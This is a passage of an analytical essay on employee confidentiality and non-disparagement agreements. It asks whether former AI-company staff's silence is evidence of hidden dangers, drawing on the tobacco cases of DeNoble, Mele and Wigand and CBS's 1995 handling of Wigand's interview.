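# Confidentiality and Non-Disparagement Agreements, and What Insiders' Silence Can Show

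## What the agreements forbid and why silence is disputed evidence

Many employers have their staff sign contracts that limit what they may say about the company, both during the job and after it. The most common is the confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, which is a promise not to disclose information that the employer treats as secret. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true statements that reveal no secret. A "gag agreement" is a contract that contains either kind of promise. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) dates the first American examples to the 1940s, when technology firms used them to protect trade secrets. In the 1980s other companies adopted them and began to use them to cover unflattering information as well. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson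 relied on one against its former scientist Jeffrey Wigand in the 1990s. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they signed one.

People disagree about whether the silence of AI companies' former employees is evidence about what those companies are doing. OpenAI alone has hundreds of former employees. One side argues that if such a company were hiding a grave danger, at least a few of them would have said so by now. The other side argues that they keep quiet because their contracts require it, and that they would be just as quiet if they knew something terrible.

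Both views found support in an open letter published in June 2024, in which eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the charges thin. The only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. A sceptic could conclude that the insiders had little to tell. But the signatories could reply, as Platformer acknowledged, that their agreements forbade them to say more. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the second view more strongly, arguing that outsiders could easily mistake former employees' silence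 for a lack of criticisms because OpenAI's exit agreement also forbade signers to reveal that they had signed it.

The claim in question, the hidden-hazard hypothesis, is that insiders know of a serious danger the company has not disclosed. This is narrower than the claim that AI is dangerous, because it excludes dangers that nobody inside has noticed and worries about future systems that the company discusses openly. An employee who calls his company reckless is making a serious charge, but he is not necessarily revealing a hidden hazard.

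### Two different promises

Suppose an engineer leaves a firm that makes batteries for electric bicycles. If she truthfully tells a friend that the firm will change its supplier in March, and the firm has not announced it, she has broken a confidentiality agreement without criticising anyone. If she says the firm handled last year's recall badly, she has broken a non-disparagement clause, even if every fact about the recall is public. The public would care most about a third statement, that the new battery catches fire in the firm's own tests. Saying that would break both promises, so she is not free to say it unless the firm releases her from both.

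Clauses in actual agreements can be very broad. *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) quotes a confidentiality agreement from the Weinstein Company, the film producer, that covered non-public information about the "personal, social, or business activities" of the company and its executives. It also quotes a non-disparagement agreement from TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, that barred workers from disparaging the company "in any manner likely to be harmful" to its business or reputation. That wording can cover true statements, because they can also be harmful.

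Public anger over OpenAI fell mainly on the non-disparagement clause, but the confidentiality agreement may matter more for a hidden hazard. A former OpenAI employee with ties to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Confidentiality agreements already cover any criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause further restricts only criticism based on public facts. That seems right as a matter of contract, but the non-disparagement clause also prevents a vague public warning ("I left because I no longer trust them") that might prompt a journalist or regulator to investigate.

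### When people sign

Most people encounter confidentiality agreements in their first-day paperwork at a new job. Arnow-Richman and colleagues also list severance agreements, dispute settlements, and staff handbooks, which can impose secrecy as company policy. In return for signing, a new hire gets the job, a departing employee usually gets severance pay, and a person who settles a claim gets money and an end to the dispute. OpenAI's exit agreement was unusual because it offered departing employees equity they already held.

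The timing of a signature affects what an outsider can infer from it. A new hire promises silence about things she has not yet seen, and an employer that gives everyone the same form reveals nothing about its secrets. Someone who signs on leaving knows what she is agreeing to keep quiet about, but an outsider can still learn little about any one signer from a standard exit form. An unusually large payment to one person would be more suggestive, though a company might also pay it to end an embarrassing lawsuit unrelated to safety.

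### How common and how broad they are

The usual estimate of how many people these contracts bind comes from a survey study by Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi (2024), *Employment Restrictions on Resource Transferability and Value Appropriation from Employees*. About 57% of US employees in 2017 were "definitely or probably bound" by a confidentiality agreement, in the wording of an earlier version of the study quoted in Hrdy and Seaman's *Beyond Trade Secrecy*. Another 8.5% did not know whether they were bound. About 88% of firms used such agreements for at least some staff. Arnow-Richman and colleagues give a figure of 73% for people in computer and mathematical jobs, the group closest to the staff of an AI company. They also report a range of 33% to 57% for the whole workforce. A wide range is to be expected, because surveys depend on people remembering what they signed and some agreements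 forbid signers to mention that the agreement exists.

The best evidence of what the contracts contain is Hrdy and Seaman's study. Because employers rarely publish their agreements, the two law professors used court files. They collected 446 confidentiality agreements disclosed in federal trade secret lawsuits from May 2016 to May 2017, and law students coded the terms of each one by hand.

| Term of the agreement | Share of the 446 |
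|---|---|
| Forbids disclosure of the covered information | 99% |
| Covers "confidential" information | 97% |
| Has no time limit | 93% |
| Forbids use of the information as well | 88% |
| Provides for an injunction on breach | 79% |
| Expressly covers trade secrets | 77% |
| Lets the employer recover its lawyers' fees | 48% |
| Has no exclusions at all | 40% |
| Excludes the employee's general skill and knowledge | 4% |

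The 97% figure matters most because "confidential" is a broader category than "trade secret," which has a legal definition that an employer must satisfy in court. In practice, "confidential" covers whatever the contract and the employer designate, which can include a test result or a safety complaint with no commercial value. The 40% of contracts without exclusions do not exempt even information that is already public.

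These percentages probably overstate the breadth of the average American contract, by an unknown amount. Hrdy and Seaman acknowledge that employers who write sweeping agreements may also be more likely to sue. They doubt that ordinary agreements are much narrower but cannot observe them. Their sample also came from an earlier collection of noncompetes, which bar people from working for a rival. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that firms that restrict their staff tend to use either a confidentiality agreement alone or one combined with a noncompete and two other restrictions, so the court files may overrepresent stricter employers.

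### What a breach costs

An injunction here is a court order to stop disclosing or using the information, and a person who defies it risks punishment by the court. In 60% of the contracts in the sample, the employee agrees in advance that a breach does "irreparable harm", which is one of the things an employer has to show to get an injunction. Courts often give that stipulation little weight. The cost of a lawsuit may frighten people more than an injunction does. Hrdy and Seaman cite a 2019 survey of intellectual property lawyers that put the median cost of litigating a trade secret case at $550,000 where less than $1 million was at stake, and at over $7.5 million in the largest cases. An employee who loses may also have to pay the other side's lawyers. The employer can also sue an outsider, such as a news organization, for tortious interference, the civil wrong of causing someone to break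 a contract with another party.

It is unclear how much of this courts would enforce. Judges enforce confidentiality agreements by default, but a growing number have refused when the contract is too broad. In a 2020 California case, a securities trader had signed an agreement that covered all information "usable in" trading securities and had no time limit. He argued that it would bar him from his profession for life. California courts have since taken the lead in refusing to enforce such terms.

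Few people who sign know this case law, and a term that no judge would uphold can still keep them quiet. The former employee with METR ties learned only later, from lawyers, that OpenAI's exit agreement was probably unenforceable. Yet the same person reported that the threat of a financial penalty had never affected any decision. The person was influenced more by a wish to be known for keeping promises, so that AI companies would keep sharing confidential information, and by the companies' informal power. A company could become less willing to collaborate, or make life harder for a critic's colleagues. This is one person's account, but it complicates both sides of the dispute, because it suggests that a contract can keep people quiet through their sense of obligation even when its penalties would not, and that some of the pressure falls on people who never signed anything.

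### What can be said for them

Confidentiality agreements have a legitimate purpose, which is to protect trade secrets. In American law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret, such as a formula, a manufacturing process or source code. A company that could not trust its staff to keep such information private would have to hide it from them, and the work would suffer. A written agreement tells employees what they must protect and helps the company prove in court that it took reasonable measures. Even critics such as Hrdy and Seaman regard an agreement confined to trade secrets as harmless. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket*, a 2026 law review note, argues that courts could enforce these agreements much more narrowly without endangering the most valuable information, because other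 areas of law already protect most of it.

In AI, there is also a safety argument for secrecy. One commenter under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* would support contracts that stop researchers from spreading insights into how to make AI systems more capable, but would oppose any contract that forbids criticism of an AI company. The distinction is a good one, because trade secrets cannot justify a non-disparagement clause. Confidentiality terms already cover them, so the clause adds restrictions only on statements that reveal no secret. Non-disparagement clauses are easier to justify in settlements, where both parties may want the quarrel to end and, as Arnow-Richman and colleagues acknowledge, a victim of misconduct may prefer privacy.

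### When silence is evidence

Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, use a standard tool of probability theory to separate silence that means something from silence that does not. The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. For the present question:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{hidden hazard})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{no hidden hazard})}$$

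A ratio above 1 should make an observer more confident in the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 should make them less confident, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave their confidence unchanged.

Suppose a man nearly always shouts when his shower runs cold. He would stay quiet perhaps one time in ten if the water were cold, and practically every time if it were warm. The ratio of those probabilities is about one tenth, so if he is in the shower and his housemate hears nothing, the housemate can be fairly sure that the boiler works. If the man has gone out for the day, the bathroom is silent whether the boiler works or not, so the ratio is 1 and the silence is no evidence either way.

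Silence can also support a suspicion. Young and colleagues give the example of a person who suspects their partner of an affair, asks, and gets no answer. Most people dislike lying, so a faithful partner would be more likely to deny it than an unfaithful one, and the missing denial pushes the ratio above 1. They also found that people reason this way. In their experiment, 325 British participants read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Participants took the silence as a bad sign, and as a worse one when the politician was the finance minister than when he was a junior member with no connection to the subject, who might simply not know the answer.

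People who cite the silence of former staff in a company's favour assume that those staff were well placed to notice a danger and would probably have spoken up. Their opponents think the silence shows little, because the contracts in effect prevent former staff from raising an alarm. A third, more suspicious reading takes the silence as a possible sign that something was wrong. A non-disparagement clause does not forbid praise, so someone who had seen nothing alarming could say so, please a former employer and perhaps help the value of their own shares. This reading is the weakest of the three, because many researchers dislike making public statements about companies at all, and a detailed reassurance about what goes on inside could itself breach a confidentiality agreement.

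Silence can still be evidence when employees are bound by these agreements. The likelihood ratio would be exactly 1 only if a person under contract were as likely to keep quiet about a grave danger as about nothing at all, and some people break contracts when enough is at stake, as Wigand did. The disagreement is over how likely people are to do so, which must depend on how grave and certain the danger looks from inside, how many people know of it, and what they stand to lose. Silence should therefore be stronger evidence against the existence of an obvious, catastrophic hazard than of an ambiguous one that an honest employee could convince herself wasn't real.

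To apply any of this, an outsider first has to find out who is under contract, which is difficult when a clause forbids signers to reveal it. Another commenter under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* observed that outsiders cannot tell whether a person who doesn't criticise the company is bound by an obligation or is acting on their own opinion. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023 and left the company the following spring. TIME reported soon afterwards that he had not commented publicly on the events and that his reasons for leaving were unknown.

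## Tobacco scientists under contract, 1983 to 1997

The tobacco industry is a good place to test arguments about what insiders' silence shows, because lawsuits, leaked papers and congressional hearings in the 1990s revealed what company scientists had known years earlier. Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele studied nicotine at Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, until 1984. Jeffrey Wigand ran research at Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American cigarette company, until 1993. All three had signed confidentiality agreements. They are not a random sample, since historians have little reason to write about scientists who kept quiet because they had nothing to reveal. Their cases can show how silence and a hidden danger coexist, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

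### What DeNoble and Mele found

DeNoble joined Philip Morris in April 1980 to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, that would test nicotine analogues, chemicals that differ slightly from nicotine. The company hoped they would act on the brain in the same way without harming the heart. He described the work years later in his *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, given in the US government's lawsuit against the company. The work was secret even from colleagues. For about two years, he and his team could not discuss it at the company's research meetings. The rats arrived at night or in the early morning, and only directors and people above them could get copies of the reports.

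In the main experiment, each rat had a tube in its vein and two levers in its cage, one that delivered a dose of nicotine and one that did nothing. Psychologists call a drug a reinforcer if a rat presses for it more and more often and keeps doing so. Other researchers had already shown that rats would take nicotine, but they had used food to get the animals started, which made it hard to tell what the rats were working for. DeNoble's team avoided the need for food by giving each dose over three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen. Rats that were also given a drug that blocks nicotine in the brain did not take the nicotine, while those given a drug that blocks it only in the rest of the body kept pressing. This showed that the rats were pressing for nicotine's effect on the brain. Nicotine was a weak reinforcer compared with cocaine, though DeNoble points out that alcohol is also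 a weak reinforcer in rats.

Mele designed an experiment on tolerance, which showed that the same dose affected a rat less as the days went by. Perhaps the most striking result was that nicotine and acetaldehyde, another component of cigarette smoke, together kept a rat pressing the lever at doses too small to do so separately. According to DeNoble, executives in New York then asked which ratio of the two was the most reinforcing. Early in this work, the staff had to call acetaldehyde by a code name, E-44.

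When the team stopped giving nicotine to rats that had received it regularly, the animals' behaviour did not change. The company's lawyers and executives could cite this as evidence that nicotine did not cause physical dependence. DeNoble testified that this was the only study his managers encouraged him to publish.

### A paper withdrawn twice

In autumn 1982 DeNoble asked permission to publish the lever-pressing experiments. Managers approved the manuscript in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it after peer review, with publication due that September. DeNoble testified that his managers told him in July to withdraw it. *Tobacco Lab*, a 1994 Los Angeles Times article, dates the order to August and notes that it coincided with a lawsuit filed on 1 August by Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, against Philip Morris and two other companies. On either date, the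 company was already concerned about litigation. At a briefing in New York, an executive had asked DeNoble, "Why should I risk a billion-dollar industry on rats pressing levers for nicotine?" Lawyers had arrived at the laboratory early that year and spent about six months reviewing and copying its records.

That November the president of Philip Morris USA came to Richmond with a company lawyer to watch the rats. The president asked whether the demonstration meant nicotine was addictive, and the lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. On 5 April 1984 DeNoble's manager congratulated him on his work and then told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. DeNoble remembers being told that this was because the research was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. The company kept him and Mele on the payroll while they looked for other jobs.

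The contract they had signed on arrival restrained them afterwards. It required DeNoble to keep his Philip Morris research confidential for life unless the company gave permission. He thought the lifelong term unusual, although Hrdy and Seaman's collection of later agreements suggests that it is close to standard. He wrote in March 1985 to ask whether he could publish, and in May the company refused. DeNoble accepted that a drug company might hold back results until it had its patents, but he thought Philip Morris was blocking his simply because it disliked them.

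In early 1986 DeNoble and Mele sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology* without permission. In April they presented the tolerance results at a scientific meeting in St. Louis. Eric Taussig, a Philip Morris lawyer, wrote to DeNoble on 23 April that he had breached his agreement. The two men spoke again in August at a psychology convention in Washington, where, according to the Los Angeles Times, Philip Morris sent a former colleague to photograph them. In his next letter, dated 10 September, Taussig warned, "Any further breach of your agreement will result in action being taken."

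DeNoble phoned Taussig to admit that the journal already had the two papers. One, on where nicotine acts in the brain, had gone to press and could not be stopped. He and Mele withdrew the other, the lever-pressing paper from 1983, for the second time. "I got scared, bottom line," DeNoble told the newspaper. He and Mele expected the legal bills from fighting Philip Morris to overwhelm them.

DeNoble and Mele were completely silent in public for about seven and a half years, from the autumn of 1986 to the spring of 1994. People sometimes say ten years, which is nearly right, but the two men gave two conference talks and published a paper in 1986. Philip Morris kept them quiet with two letters and an angry telephone call. It never sued them, so an outsider who searched court records for signs that the company was gagging its scientists would have found nothing about either man.

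### How the story reached Congress

Before the paper's first withdrawal, DeNoble had sent a draft to Jack Henningfield, a friend from his postdoctoral years, as scientists often do. By 1994 Henningfield was a senior researcher at the National Institute on Drug Abuse, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering whether to regulate nicotine as a drug. In March its commissioner, David Kessler, mentioned a rumour that a tobacco company had once tested whether rats would give themselves nicotine. Henningfield remembered the paper and told him about it. On 25 March both men described the paper to a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat and a leading critic of the industry. Waxman released copies on 31 March, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994).

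The journal's former editor, Herbert Barry, then confirmed that the company had forced the withdrawal. Barry, a university scientist who did not work for Philip Morris, had kept quiet for more than ten years. *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*, in the Deseret News, reports that he considered the matter confidential but agreed to confirm the facts once the FDA and Waxman approached him.

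DeNoble's first contact was with FDA investigators, in about February 1994 by his recollection. He told them that a secrecy agreement bound him, which was useful because they then knew that a contract was keeping him from answering. He met Waxman's staff in March and Kessler in early April. On 14 April, members of the subcommittee pressed the heads of the tobacco companies to hand over all their animal research. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the executives agreed reluctantly, and that one who tried to hold back trade secrets was threatened with a subpoena. Philip Morris also lifted DeNoble's and Mele's agreements at the subcommittee's request. The printed hearings, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Regulation of tobacco products* (1995), confirm that the two men testified on 28 April.

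These two men were first able to speak fully to the government, because a legislator had enough power to make the company give way. No journalist had found them, and neither man had looked for one. Mele said afterwards that he was glad to have told the scientific community without "getting on '60 Minutes' or anything like that".

### Philip Morris's defence

Philip Morris denied that it had suppressed anything. Its president, William Campbell, told the subcommittee under oath on 14 April that DeNoble had published two full papers and five abstracts on related questions, according to the hearing transcript in *Nicotine and Tobacco* by Frontline, the American public television documentary series. The disputed manuscript reported that rats did not become physically dependent on nicotine. Other scientists had shown nicotine to be a reinforcer by 1981, and Henningfield had cited the manuscript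 in a 1984 review. The company had earlier pointed out that it never sought an injunction against DeNoble, and that employers in almost every industry review research before staff publish it. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientists Say Nicotine Research Was Suppressed* (1994) that, after the two scientists testified, a senior vice president complained that DeNoble had changed his opinions over time and now made his findings sound more dramatic than they were.

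Some of this is fair. DeNoble had written memos telling his managers that a reinforcer is not necessarily addictive, and he told the subcommittee that rat studies cannot prove addiction, although he called the results a strong indicator. Henningfield's estimate that the withdrawal set the field back at least six years looks high, because at least three earlier studies had tested the same thing, though less cleanly. Even Waxman conceded that Philip Morris owned the research and probably had no legal duty to publish it.

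The point about DeNoble's other publications is less persuasive, because his managers chose what he could publish. They encouraged him to publish the finding that rats showed no withdrawal symptoms, and Campbell defended the company by quoting a published abstract that reported it. They held back the lever-pressing paper, and the acetaldehyde work was so confidential that DeNoble never tried to publish it. Anyone who looked up DeNoble in a library in 1990 would have found a scientist who seemed free to write about nicotine and whose published results were mostly reassuring. That record was more misleading than no publications at all, which might have made a reader wonder why.

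The company's claim about injunctions is true but irrelevant, since it got what it wanted by letter. Its statement also described only "one instance" in which DeNoble had skipped the review process. He had gone through that process in 1982, and the company had approved the paper and then reversed its decision.

### Wigand's two agreements

Wigand became vice president of research at Brown & Williamson in 1989, at a salary of $300,000 a year. The company had hired him to work on a safer cigarette and then dropped the project. *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner 1996), a Vanity Fair article, says he turned against the company in late 1992, when he read a government report that coumarin, a flavouring in its pipe tobacco, caused tumours in rats and mice. By his account, he told Thomas Sandefur, who would soon testify before Waxman as chief executive, that the company had to remove the coumarin,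 and Sandefur replied that removing it would hurt sales. Wigand also alleged that lawyers edited scientific documents and controlled the research programme to limit what a plaintiff could use in court.

In the 1960s, scientists did research for Brown & Williamson that anti-tobacco activists regard as proof that cigarettes were addictive and caused cancer. Wigand, who later became the company's head of research, says he learned of those studies only after he had left. If the head of research could be unaware of them, his silence about them would not have been evidence that they did not exist, whether or not he was under contract.

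Brown & Williamson dismissed Jeffrey Wigand in March 1993. Frontline's chronology, *anatomy of a decision*, records that he signed a confidentiality agreement to receive his severance benefits. Unlike DeNoble, who had signed when he was hired, Wigand already knew what he was promising to keep quiet about.

In September the company sued Wigand and suspended his severance payments and health insurance. It claimed he had violated the agreement by discussing his severance terms with another company executive, a conversation that had nothing to do with cigarettes or health. Wigand learned from the suit how much he could lose by breaching the agreement, and that the company would act on even a minor breach. Unlike DeNoble, who had only had to imagine what Philip Morris might do to him, Wigand lost his family's income and insurance within six months of signing.

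He settled in November by signing a second agreement, stricter than the first and binding for life, and the company restored his benefits. By then federal investigators had called him to testify in a Justice Department inquiry into a Philip Morris programme to develop a "fire-safe" cigarette, one less likely to start a fire if a smoker drops it. Frontline reports that Brown & Williamson knew he had been called.

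This sequence looks bad for Brown & Williamson, which tightened one man's contract when it knew he was about to become a witness. An innocent explanation is that the two sides were settling a lawsuit over an alleged breach, and an employer would then ask any employee for clearer and tougher terms. The federal inquiry also concerned a competitor's product. Still, he was the company's former head of research and was unhappy with it, and it is hard to believe that the prospect of him answering investigators' questions played no part. An outsider could have learned something from the two contracts and their dates, but no outsider could see them at the time.

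### Private disclosure in 1994

In early February 1994 Wigand met Lowell Bergman, a producer at CBS's *60 Minutes*. Bergman had received secret Philip Morris documents from an anonymous source and needed a scientist to interpret them. Wigand did so as a paid consultant, reportedly for about $12,000. Philip Morris was a rival of his former employer, Brown & Williamson, so he could explain the documents without necessarily revealing anything about Brown & Williamson.

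Wigand first helped to expose his own industry at length through the FDA. An FDA agent telephoned him after rumours spread that he was talking to CBS. According to Frontline's profile *Jeffrey Wigand*, he was persuaded to cooperate by the hearing of 14 April, at which Sandefur and six other chief executives told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. By the end of that summer he had helped the agency to obtain thousands of pages of evidence about how companies made cigarettes stronger and more addictive. For more than a year, one of the industry's best-placed former scientists helped its would-be regulator without saying so publicly, and to newspaper readers he looked like any former employee with nothing to say.

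Brown & Williamson's secrets also reached the public through leaked documents, well before Wigand went public. Merrell Williams had copied thousands of pages of the company's internal papers at a law firm in Louisville. In May 1994 some 4,000 pages arrived anonymously at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in San Francisco. The New York Times ran long articles based on the papers in June, and Glantz put them on the internet a year later.

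### What an observer would have concluded in early 1994

In February 1994, DeNoble, Mele and Wigand had all left the cigarette industry, and none of them was making public accusations. Anyone trying to work out whether the companies knew more about nicotine than they admitted would have been wrong to infer from this silence that Philip Morris's laboratory had found nothing awkward, or that its scientists were content. The company had twice made them withdraw a paper. They had asked to publish, been refused, and gone ahead until a lawyer threatened them. By that summer, Wigand's public silence also concealed a great deal of private talk.

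A jury had already made a similar mistake in 1988, when it found Philip Morris not liable in the Cipollone case. The Los Angeles Times reports that this was partly because the jurors did not believe that Cipollone was hooked or that the manufacturers had deliberately concealed information about addiction. One of the family's lawyers later said that the DeNoble paper would have helped. The jurors had to decide whether a company had hidden something, and two people who could have told them about a suppressed paper were keeping quiet because of a letter. Still, the jurors were weighing courtroom evidence rather than the silence of former staff, and the paper might not have changed the verdict.

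The observer could have got the main answer about cigarettes right from the public science alone. The surgeon general had declared nicotine addictive in 1988. The silence hid what the companies had found in their own laboratories and what they did about it. The acetaldehyde research is a better example of the hidden-hazard hypothesis than the nicotine paper, because other scientists were already publishing on nicotine. When DeNoble testified in the government's lawsuit, some twenty years after the experiments, he still knew of no publication of the work on nicotine and acetaldehyde combined.

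People did talk about DeNoble's findings, but the information stayed within a small professional circle for more than a decade. About a dozen people worked in his wider research group, three or four of them with him in the laboratory at any one time, and managers in Richmond and executives in New York also knew the results. Henningfield knew in 1983 that the company had stopped the paper, and two audiences of scientists heard some of the findings in 1986. Another Philip Morris scientist, Ian Uydess, had seen a cigarette filter that DeNoble sketched in 1982. Uydess left the company in 1989 but did not give the FDA a sworn affidavit disputing Campbell's testimony until March 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997).

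Who was asking also mattered. DeNoble, Barry and Wigand all told officials what they knew after officials contacted them, and none of the three had gone public about his company before that. A former employee may be willing to answer a regulator's questions but never volunteer anything to a reporter. Silence therefore means much less when nobody with authority has asked than when investigators have asked and learned nothing.

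### The suit of 1995 and the company's case

Wigand recorded an interview with *60 Minutes* on 3 August 1995, which CBS withheld for fear of a lawsuit over his contract. In October the Wall Street Journal reported, with his guidance but without naming him, that cigarette makers added ammonia compounds to make the nicotine that smokers inhaled more potent. On 17 November the New York Daily News identified him as the source for *60 Minutes*. Brown & Williamson sued him that month, and a Kentucky judge temporarily banned him from talking about research into the ill effects of tobacco. *Defendant to Challenge Brown & Williamson Order* (Los Angeles Times, 23 November 1995) reported that his lawyer would ask the judge to revoke the order.

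Brown & Williamson had a serious case against Wigand and was probably right that he had broken his promise of silence. He had accepted severance payments and help in finding a new job in return for that promise, and then agreed to an interview on national television. The company accused him of fraud and theft as well as breach of contract, and alleged that he was secretly selling himself as an expert witness in lawsuits against the industry. That allegation had some basis, since he had taken consulting money from CBS, and ABC had listed him as an expert witness in its defence against a suit by Philip Morris. In June 1996 a New York appeals court refused to make CBS hand over its unused footage, saying that the interview as broadcast already gave the company "ample proof" for its claims, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Quashing of '60 Minutes' tobacco subpoenas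 upheld* (1996). The court ruled only on the subpoenas and did not decide whether Wigand was liable.

The company's position on whether Wigand was telling the truth was awkward. It claimed that he had disclosed proprietary information, which suggests the information was real, but it also tried to destroy his credibility. Mike Wallace told viewers in the broadcast, which a senator had printed in the Congressional Record (1996), that the company had employed investigators to search every part of Wigand's life and a publicist to place damaging stories about him. The Wall Street Journal examined the charges against Wigand and found "scant evidence" for them.

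On 29 November, six days after the report of the restraining order, Wigand gave a deposition, sworn testimony taken before trial, in Mississippi's lawsuit to recover the cost of treating smokers. Lawyers on the state's side had asked for it. The deposition let him put his allegations on a legal record rather than just give them to a reporter. The transcript was confidential at first, but The Wall Street Journal obtained it and published it in full on 26 January 1996. CBS broadcast the interview nine days later. Frontline notes that other news organisations had already reported its substance by then.

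By June 1997 Wigand was teaching high school science on $30,000 a year, his marriage had broken down, and detectives paid by the industry were following him. Brown & Williamson had dismissed him from his $300,000 job before he disclosed anything, although Frontline counts that loss among the consequences of speaking out. His later losses are better evidence of the harm disclosure did him. Brown & Williamson's lawsuit against him was still pending that month, when the tobacco companies reached a national settlement with a group of state attorneys general. The company dropped the suit as part of the deal.

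## Why CBS withheld the Wigand interview in 1995

CBS kept Wigand's interview off the air for six months because of his confidentiality agreement with Brown & Williamson, although the network was not a party to it. CBS's lawyers feared that the company would sue the network for tortious interference, claiming it had caused Wigand to break the agreement. If such suits can succeed, an insider's agreement also restrains every newspaper and broadcaster that might carry the story. The public then hears the story only if both the insider and a publisher are willing to take the risk.

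### How a contract reaches people who never signed it

The usual definition of tortious interference comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a scholarly summary of American common law that many courts follow. Under this definition, a person is liable for "intentionally and improperly" interfering with a contract between two others by inducing one of them not to perform it. Brown & Williamson would have had to show that CBS knew of Wigand's agreement and improperly persuaded him to break it, and that the tobacco company lost money as a result.

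*In Search of a Smoking Gun* (Chasteen, 1998) traces the modern claim of tortious interference to an English case of 1853. A theatre operator had persuaded a singer to break her contract with another theatre and sing at his, and the court found against him even though he had used neither force nor fraud. Most claims since then have been between business competitors. In the 1980s, for example, a Texas jury awarded the oil company Pennzoil $10.53 billion against its rival Texaco.

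In one respect this claim is more dangerous to a news organisation than libel. Truth is a defence to libel but not to interference, which depends on the source having revealed a real secret. Lowell Bergman, the *60 Minutes* producer who had found Wigand, recalled in a 1999 Frontline interview, *a talk with lowell bergman*, learning at CBS that there would have been no interference if Wigand had made up everything he said on camera. "So the truer the story the greater the damages," Bergman said. This works against anyone hoping to learn of a hidden hazard, because publishers have the most to fear from the claim when the insider is right.

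The outsider can also be liable even if no court would enforce the contract against the employee, so an agreement too broad to bind Wigand might still have exposed CBS to liability. Chasteen adds that if the interview was an interference, CBS had already committed it by recording him, and broadcasting would mainly have raised the damages. Goodale (1995), in *'60 Minutes' v. CBS and Vice Versa*, likewise thought that an employer would recover very little in a suit over the newsgathering alone and far more in a suit over the broadcast. On that reasoning, it made sense for the lawyers to shelve the interview even though CBS had already recorded it.

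### The defences, and the lack of precedent

In court, the two sides would have argued mostly over the word "improperly". The Restatement lists seven factors for a judge to weigh, including the outsider's motive, the public interest and how directly the outsider caused the breach. LDRC's *LibelLetter* (1995), a newsletter for lawyers who defend the press, quotes a comment in a leading textbook that this is not a list to "inspire one to predict an outcome". States also disagreed about whether the employer had to prove that the interference was improper or the outsider had to justify it.

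Goodale, who had represented the New York Times in the Pentagon Papers case, applied the seven factors to facts much like those at CBS and called the result a "slam dunk" for the network. CBS wanted to inform the public and did not compete with Brown & Williamson, and Wigand might well have talked to someone else anyway. But Goodale assumed, in CBS's favour, that the information was true and was not a trade secret. He also assumed that CBS had promised to cover the source's costs only if the employer sued him for libel, though Wigand's lawyer had asked for more.

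CBS could also have relied on the First Amendment's protection of the press, but one Supreme Court decision supported that defense and another weakened it. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Court held that a public figure could not avoid the strict rules of libel by suing over emotional distress instead. Brown & Williamson would have been attempting something similar, since its interference claim would not have required it to allege any falsehood. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers had promised a source anonymity and then named him, and he lost his job. The Court held that the First Amendment did not excuse them, because the law on keeping promises applies to everybody. This reasoning could have counted against CBS, since the law on interference is also general. Chasteen concludes that the press would have had significant protection, though he had to base his argument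 on cases about other wrongs.

Goodale knew of no reported case in which anyone had sued a news organisation for interference alone over something it published. Companies had added interference claims to libel suits, but judges had almost always dismissed those claims. Brown & Williamson had done this in an earlier dispute with CBS. It lost on interference but won on libel, and *Fighting Back* (Shepard, 1996) reports that CBS paid it $3 million in 1985.

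LDRC found one close parallel, in which a man sued a television talk show for interviewing his former wife, although the producers knew that the couple's separation agreement bound her to confidentiality. A New York trial judge dismissed the claim in August 1995, holding that the press was not liable for using routine methods to get a newsworthy story. The ruling was encouraging for CBS, but a judge in Kentucky, where Brown & Williamson had its headquarters, did not have to follow it. No publisher was known to have lost such a case, but no higher court had ruled that publishers were protected.

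### From the interview to the broadcast

According to Frontline's chronology, the legal negotiations began in June 1995, when Wigand's lawyer and CBS's lawyers discussed who would pay if someone sued over the interview. On 1 August CBS's chairman, Laurence Tisch, announced that Westinghouse Electric would buy the network for $5.4 billion. Two days later the correspondent Mike Wallace interviewed Wigand and his wife. Bergman gave Wigand a handwritten note promising that CBS would not air the interview without his permission.

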